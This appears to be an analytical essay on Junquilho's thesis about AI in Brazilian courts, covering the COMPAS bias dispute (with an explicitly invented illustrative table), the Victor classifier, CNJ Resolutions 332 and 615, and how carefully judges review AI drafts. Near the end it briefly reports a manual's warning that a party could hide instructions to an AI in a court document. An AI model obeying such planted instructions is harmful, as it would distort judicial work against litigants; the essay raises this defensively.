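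Her main example is again COMPAS. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, and reported that the program discriminated against black defendants, who tended to get higher scores. Junquilho treats this as proof of bias and leaves out the dispute that followed. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were more likely than white ones to have been rated high risk. The company replied that a high rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Both statements can be true, as these invented figures show:

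| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Rated high risk | 500 | 200 |
| Rated high risk and reoffend | 350 | 140 |
| Rated high risk but do not reoffend | 150 | 60 |
| Share of non-reoffenders rated high risk | 30% | 7.5% |

A high rating is right 70% of the time in both groups, yet people in Group A who do not reoffend are four times as likely to be wrongly rated high as those in Group B. This happens because the groups have different reoffending rates, a difference that may itself reflect unequal policing. The principle of equity does not determine which of the two measures a court should equalise.

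Junquilho's Brazilian example is a study by the Brazilian Jurimetrics Association, which applies statistics to law. It found wide differences in how often the criminal chambers of São Paulo's state court reverse decisions on appeal. She compares it with the ProPublica report and concludes that both undermine the myth of impartial justice. But the two measure different things. If the chambers receive similar cases, the São Paulo figures show that a defendant's chances depend on which chamber hears the appeal. They do not show that any group fares worse than another. The figures also describe decisions by human judges, so they are evidence of what data analysis can uncover, not of bias in AI.

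The technologist from the Brasília laboratory considered bias useful because a biased model shows people what they have been doing, and they can then correct the data and train another. The computer scientist disagreed, arguing that bias comes from patterns in society that technology cannot solve. Junquilho thinks that AI mostly copies human bias, but can also worsen it through repetition or poor design, and can expose it. She does not think AI can correct bias without political will and cultural change. In the meantime, she recommends representative data, diverse teams and regular audits. She had trouble finding women and black researchers in technology to interview, which suggests that diverse teams will be hard to assemble.

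Junquilho gives no evidence that Victor is biased against any group. The comparison with COMPAS is limited because Victor sorts documents and does not score people, but Victor could still make more mistakes with some parties' appeals than with others'. The Brasília technologist said that courts receive documents in every format, even mobile phone photographs. A program that converts images to text will probably misread low-quality photographs more often than clean files, and if poorer litigants send more of these photographs, their appeals will get more wrong labels. To check this, a researcher would need Victor's suggestions, the final themes and some information about the parties. Junquilho observes that ProPublica could study COMPAS only because it obtained the equivalent data.

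## The human judge and the rules for court AI

In their 2018 article on Victor, Maia Filho and Junquilho left the final decision to people and thought machines were still far from replacing skilled legal work. They based that forecast on the limits of the programs of the time, and courts now use AI for some of the work it covered. Bonin (2026), in *STJ vai treinar ministros do tribunal sobre uso de inteligência artificial*, reported in November that the STJ would train its justices to use Logos, which produces case reports and draft decisions. Junquilho's case for a human judge would now be weaker if it depended on the forecast.

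### Why a person should decide

All eleven people Junquilho interviewed for her thesis said that no court should let AI decide a case without human supervision, in any area of law. Most of them also thought courts could no longer avoid using AI. The trial judge called it an illusion that courts could cope with every stage of their cases without technology, and the state appeal judge expected it to give judges more time for hard cases. One sociologist said some decisions are so routine that nobody should need a lawyer for them. The computer scientist was more doubtful and asked whether people really need AI everywhere they now use it. Junquilho agreed with her that a court should have a better reason for an AI project than innovation for its own sake.

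Junquilho gives several reasons for keeping a human judge. She writes that law deals with people's emotions and pain, and that a judge has to feel in order to decide. The trial judge told Junquilho that the way a witness gives evidence can completely change her own impression of the facts. Junquilho also holds that a democratic state needs a person who can assess what is particular about each case. She notes that AI models do not currently count as moral agents, so the people who build and use them must take the precautions.

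The argument from feeling depends on what machines lack, so it would be much weaker if a program came to assess testimony better than judges do. It also applies to some cases more than others. A judge's impression of a witness, for example, matters little in deciding whether an extraordinary appeal fits a theme.

Her remark about moral agents suggests a more durable argument, based on responsibility. The CNJ can discipline a judge but not a program, even if the program makes fewer mistakes, so her case does not depend on the 2018 forecast. But responsibility alone requires only that a person answer for the decision, and a judge who signs a draft without reading it still answers for it. For a human to make the decision, the judge's review has to be thorough enough to change the result when the draft is wrong. Junquilho asks for at least "some type" of human review but does not say how thorough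 it should be.

### Resolution 332 and the European charter

The CNJ first regulated court AI in August 2020. Under the CNJ's *Resolução nº 332, de 21 de agosto de 2020* (2020), courts had to:

- keep AI compatible with fundamental rights and train it on representative data;
- check each model for discriminatory tendencies before putting it into use, correct any they found, and stop using the model if they could not;
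- state what a model was for, document its risks and give a "satisfactory" explanation of any decision it proposed, which a human authority could audit;
- let judges and staff review a proposal and the data behind it without being bound by it;
- tell litigants and lawyers in clear language when a service used AI.

Under Article 19, courts choosing a technique for systems that help draft judicial decisions also had to give most weight to whether it could explain the steps that led to the result. For these systems, the rule settled the conflict between accuracy and clarity that general principles leave open. Junquilho does not mention the rule in her summary of that chapter, although it answers a question she raises elsewhere in the thesis.

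The CNJ was cautious but vague about criminal cases. Article 23 stated that the use of AI in them "should not be encouraged", above all for predicting decisions. It made exceptions for tools that help calculate sentences, check limitation periods, verify recidivism or sort files. A tool for verifying recidivism was not to suggest a conclusion worse for the defendant than the judge would have reached without it. A court could check this only if the judge decided before seeing the tool's answer, which would defeat most of the tool's purpose.

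Junquilho compares these rules with the European ethical charter on AI in judicial systems, which the CNJ cites in its preamble. The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice, a body of the Council of Europe, adopted the charter in December 2018. It has five principles:

- respect for fundamental rights;
- non-discrimination;
- quality and security;
- transparency, impartiality and fairness;
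- user control.

She finds all five in the Brazilian resolution too. The charter goes further than the resolution in sorting uses by risk. It accepts some, such as online dispute resolution, with considerable precautions. It calls for more research before courts profile judges or try to anticipate their decisions, and it expresses the most extreme reservations about profiling people in criminal cases. It also includes a checklist for developers. The CNJ provided for investigating and punishing people who broke its rules, but the charter has no sanctions.

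Junquilho's main criticism of both documents is that they contain many principles and few practical rules. She asks what would count as a satisfactory explanation, how a court should test a model for discrimination, and how it should test models already in use before 2020. The CNJ did not specify who would punish offenders or by what procedure. It preferred open-source software but still permitted closed code. The charter calls for a balance between trade secrets and transparency but gives no criteria for it.

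Some of this detail would not belong in a general resolution, because a test that suits a document classifier may not suit a program that drafts text. Her objection to Article 23 is harder to answer. She asks whether "not encouraged" means that courts may use AI in criminal cases as long as they do not advertise it. A court planning such a project could not tell from the article whether it was allowed.

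### The case for binding rules

Junquilho concludes that Brazil needs a general law on AI, with more specific rules for each sector and classes of risk. She draws much of her argument from her interviews. A law professor counted about eleven AI bills in Congress in 2021 and thought they mostly repeated principles that developers were already trying to follow. One sociologist criticised bill 21/2020 for setting no consequences for anyone who ignored it. Another said he knew of no company that opposed ethical AI but many that opposed regulation. The lack of clear rules also worried developers. The technologist from the federal court said he worked more slowly to make sure everything his team did was legal and ethical.

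She calls her model "regulated self-regulation", a term she takes from the legal scholar Juliano Maranhão. Congress would set binding minimum standards and say who is responsible for what. The body in charge of each sector, which for the courts is the CNJ, would then define the risks and controls for its field. She wants every project to have impact reports, thorough records, continuous audits and security tests. She also suggests an ethics council for each project, for outside control of the riskiest uses. But she warns against limits so heavy that they create new bottlenecks in the courts.

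Risk classes would help to avoid such bottlenecks, since a program that transcribes hearings does not need the same controls as one that assesses evidence. They work less well for general-purpose systems, whose class depends on what the judge asks them to do. The same chatbot can correct a judge's spelling or recommend a verdict.

Her model also gives judges a large role in regulating themselves, because most members of the CNJ are judges. A general law would limit their freedom, but until Congress passes one, the sector has to rely on its own rules alone. In *A transparência no uso de IA generativa pelo Judiciário*, Brochado and Soares (2026) discuss the limits of judicial self-regulation together with impact assessment. The two are closely linked under the CNJ's current rules, because each court classifies its own systems and only a high-risk classification automatically requires an assessment.

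### What Resolution 615 changed

By 2024 the CNJ needed rules for generative AI. It first drafted them as an amendment to Resolution 332 and held a public hearing from 25 to 27 September (CNJ, 2024). Junquilho coordinated the panel on the use of AI in judicial decisions. According to the programme, the panel's four speakers covered errors and bias, access to justice, assistants for drafting decisions, and the effect of generative AI on how judges decide. The programme lists no talk by Junquilho, so her role as coordinator does not show what she thought of the draft.

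The CNJ eventually replaced the old resolution with *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025), which took effect 120 days after publication and gave courts twelve months to adapt their existing systems. The new resolution divides uses of AI into three groups.

Courts may not use AI that prevents human review. They may not base decisions on programs that predict crime or reoffending from people's traits or behaviour, which rules out tools like COMPAS. The CNJ also banned systems that rank people to judge the merit of their claims or the credibility of their testimony, and systems that identify emotions from biometric data.

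High-risk uses include assessing evidence, interpreting facts as crimes and reaching conclusions about how a rule or precedent applies to particular facts. A court that wants AI for these purposes must carry out an impact assessment, publish its conclusions and submit the system to regular audits.

Low-risk uses include sorting and summarising documents, finding relevant precedents, transcribing hearings and producing text to help a judge write a decision. Courts must register these systems and review them periodically, but don't normally have to assess their impact.

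Judges and staff may use generative AI, preferably through a system their court provides. If the court has none, they may subscribe to a commercial one, provided they take training and do not use it for high-risk tasks. They also must not give it confidential material unless that material is anonymised or otherwise protected. The judge must always guide, interpret, verify and review the output, and remains fully responsible for the decision and the information in it.

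Many of these rules resemble what Junquilho had recommended three years earlier:

| Junquilho's recommendation (2022) | CNJ rule (2025) |
|---|---|
| A binding general law, with sector rules beneath it | Sector rules only, since the CNJ cannot pass a general law |
| Classes of risk | Banned, high-risk and low-risk uses |
| Impact reports and continuous audits for every project | Impact assessments and regular audits for high-risk systems, lighter checks for the rest |
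| An ethics council for each project | One national committee, plus people or committees responsible within each court |
| Human review of every decision | The judge must review AI output and is fully responsible |
| Precise limits in criminal cases | A ban on predicting crime from personal traits; interpreting facts as crimes is high-risk |
| New procedural rules for appealing against decisions that used AI | A general principle that people can contest AI results, but no new appeal |
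| Clear responsibility and consequences | Monitoring "without disciplinary character" |

The CNJ may have taken the ideas it shares with her from other sources. The European charter already sorted court AI by risk, and she cites the European Union's proposed regulation as a model for doing so. The appeal is missing because the CNJ has limited powers over procedure.

The CNJ departed from what she wanted on two points. She had complained that the 2020 rule on punishment was unclear, and the CNJ dropped it instead of clarifying it. The national committee can set a deadline for a court to correct a problem and can report it to another authority, but its monitoring is not disciplinary. The CNJ also weakened the duty to explain. It removed the old preference for techniques that can explain their steps, and courts must now provide explanations "whenever technically possible". A court can therefore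 use a more opaque model for drafting than Article 19 of the old resolution would have favoured.

The committee sets the criteria for classifying risk, can move a system to a different class and must publish an annual report. Under the 2025 text, only the members from the CNJ, the courts and the judges' schools and associations could vote, while representatives of lawyers, prosecutors, public defenders and civil society could only speak. The CNJ later amended the article on the committee in *Resolução nº 674, de 25 de março de 2026* (2026). Fachin has since approved the committee's internal rules, the *Regimento Interno do Comitê Nacional de Inteligência Artificial do Judiciário*.

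### The line between drafting and deciding

The classification is least clear for draft judgments. Helping a judge to write one is low-risk, but reaching a conclusion about how the law applies to the facts is high-risk, and a complete draft contains such a conclusion. The CNJ tries to separate the two by requiring the judge to instruct the program, especially on the merits, and to decide on the final version. If a judge decides that a bank must repay a customer and asks the program to write up the reasons, the use is low-risk. If the judge instead uploads the file and asks who should win, the use is high-risk, and the judge may not use a commercial chatbot for it. The two drafts might be identical, so an auditor would need the judge's instructions to tell them apart.

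Barboza and Buss (2026), in *Quem decide o que o juiz vê?* ("Who decides what the judge sees?"), argue that the resolution still fails to control decisive stages of judging. The list of low-risk uses supports their concern. If a program summarises a file and leaves out the fact that makes the case unusual, a judge may review the draft carefully and still miss the error. A system that matched appeals to precedents, as Victor does, would probably also count as low-risk in a lower court, although a wrong match can end an appeal.

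The CNJ could reply that a person must supervise these tools too, and that a full impact assessment for every summariser would cost too much. But supervision catches an omission only if somebody compares the summary with the file. A court could require that comparison for the most consequential summaries without treating every transcription program as high-risk.

### Human review in 2026

AI is now common in the courts, but it is much harder to establish how carefully judges check its output. In July 2026, *IA já está em 59% dos órgãos públicos* (Camargo, 2026) reported a survey that found AI in 94% of judicial bodies, compared with 59% of federal and state public bodies overall and 27% of city governments.

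Galf (2026), in *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle*, interviewed Roberto Luiz Corcioli Filho, a judge in São Paulo who moved to a civil court in 2025. He said he took the post only because he was willing to learn to use AI, given the "absurd" volume of work and how repetitive it was. He made AI part of his team's routine and insists that they check everything. His account shows that a judge can take the rule seriously, but it is one judge's description of his own practice.

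The workload makes such care difficult. The CNJ's figures on pending and closed cases imply that the average judge closes roughly 2,400 cases a year, or about eleven each working day. That leaves about 45 minutes per case in an eight-hour day, even if the judge holds no hearings. Staff do much of the work and many cases are simple, but a judge under this pressure has a strong reason to trust a draft that reads well.

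Careful review seemed to use up the time saved by Victor's theme labels, but it need not do so with drafts, because checking a draft is usually quicker than writing one, at least for a judge who already knows the case. Saving time this way becomes risky when the judge also relies on AI to summarize the case, because the draft and the judge's knowledge of the case can then contain the same mistake.

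A manual from the Rio de Janeiro judges' school recommends safeguards against this. Queiroz (2026), in *Judiciário ganha manual de boas práticas para uso de IA*, reports that it allows AI in nearly every stage of preparing a decision, from the first analysis of the file to the final revision. Cláudio dell'Orto, who had spoken about drafting assistants on Junquilho's panel, co-wrote it. Under the manual, judges should check every legal reference against the original source, keep track of where information came from, and make sure the program does not present a party's allegation as a proven fact. It also warns that a party could hide instructions to the AI in a court document. The precautions are sensible, but the manual is only guidance and has no data on how many decisions judges have prepared with AI.

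The parties usually do not find out either. Motta (2026), in *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna*, reported on 2 December that judges' use of AI had soared, according to CNJ data, while only 5.5% of judges systematically disclosed it. Resolution 615 lets judges choose whether to mention generative AI in a decision, so those who do not are not necessarily breaking the rules. The court's internal system must still record its use automatically. The 5.5% figure also does not measure how well judges review AI drafts, since they can check a draft thoroughly, or not at all, whether or not they mention AI.

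The figure does show how far practice is from the transparency Junquilho asked for in her thesis. A litigant who does not know that a program summarised the file has less reason to look for the kind of omission programs make. But disclosure might also lead losing parties to challenge sound decisions merely because the judge used AI. The CNJ seems to have had this in mind when it wrote that transparency should not harm the efficiency or credibility of judicial decisions.

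The internal records show that a judge used AI, but not whether the judge read the file. If courts also kept the program's original draft, an independent reviewer could help test the rule of human review by comparing the draft and the signed decision with the file in a sample of cases, and counting how many of the program's mistakes the judge had corrected.
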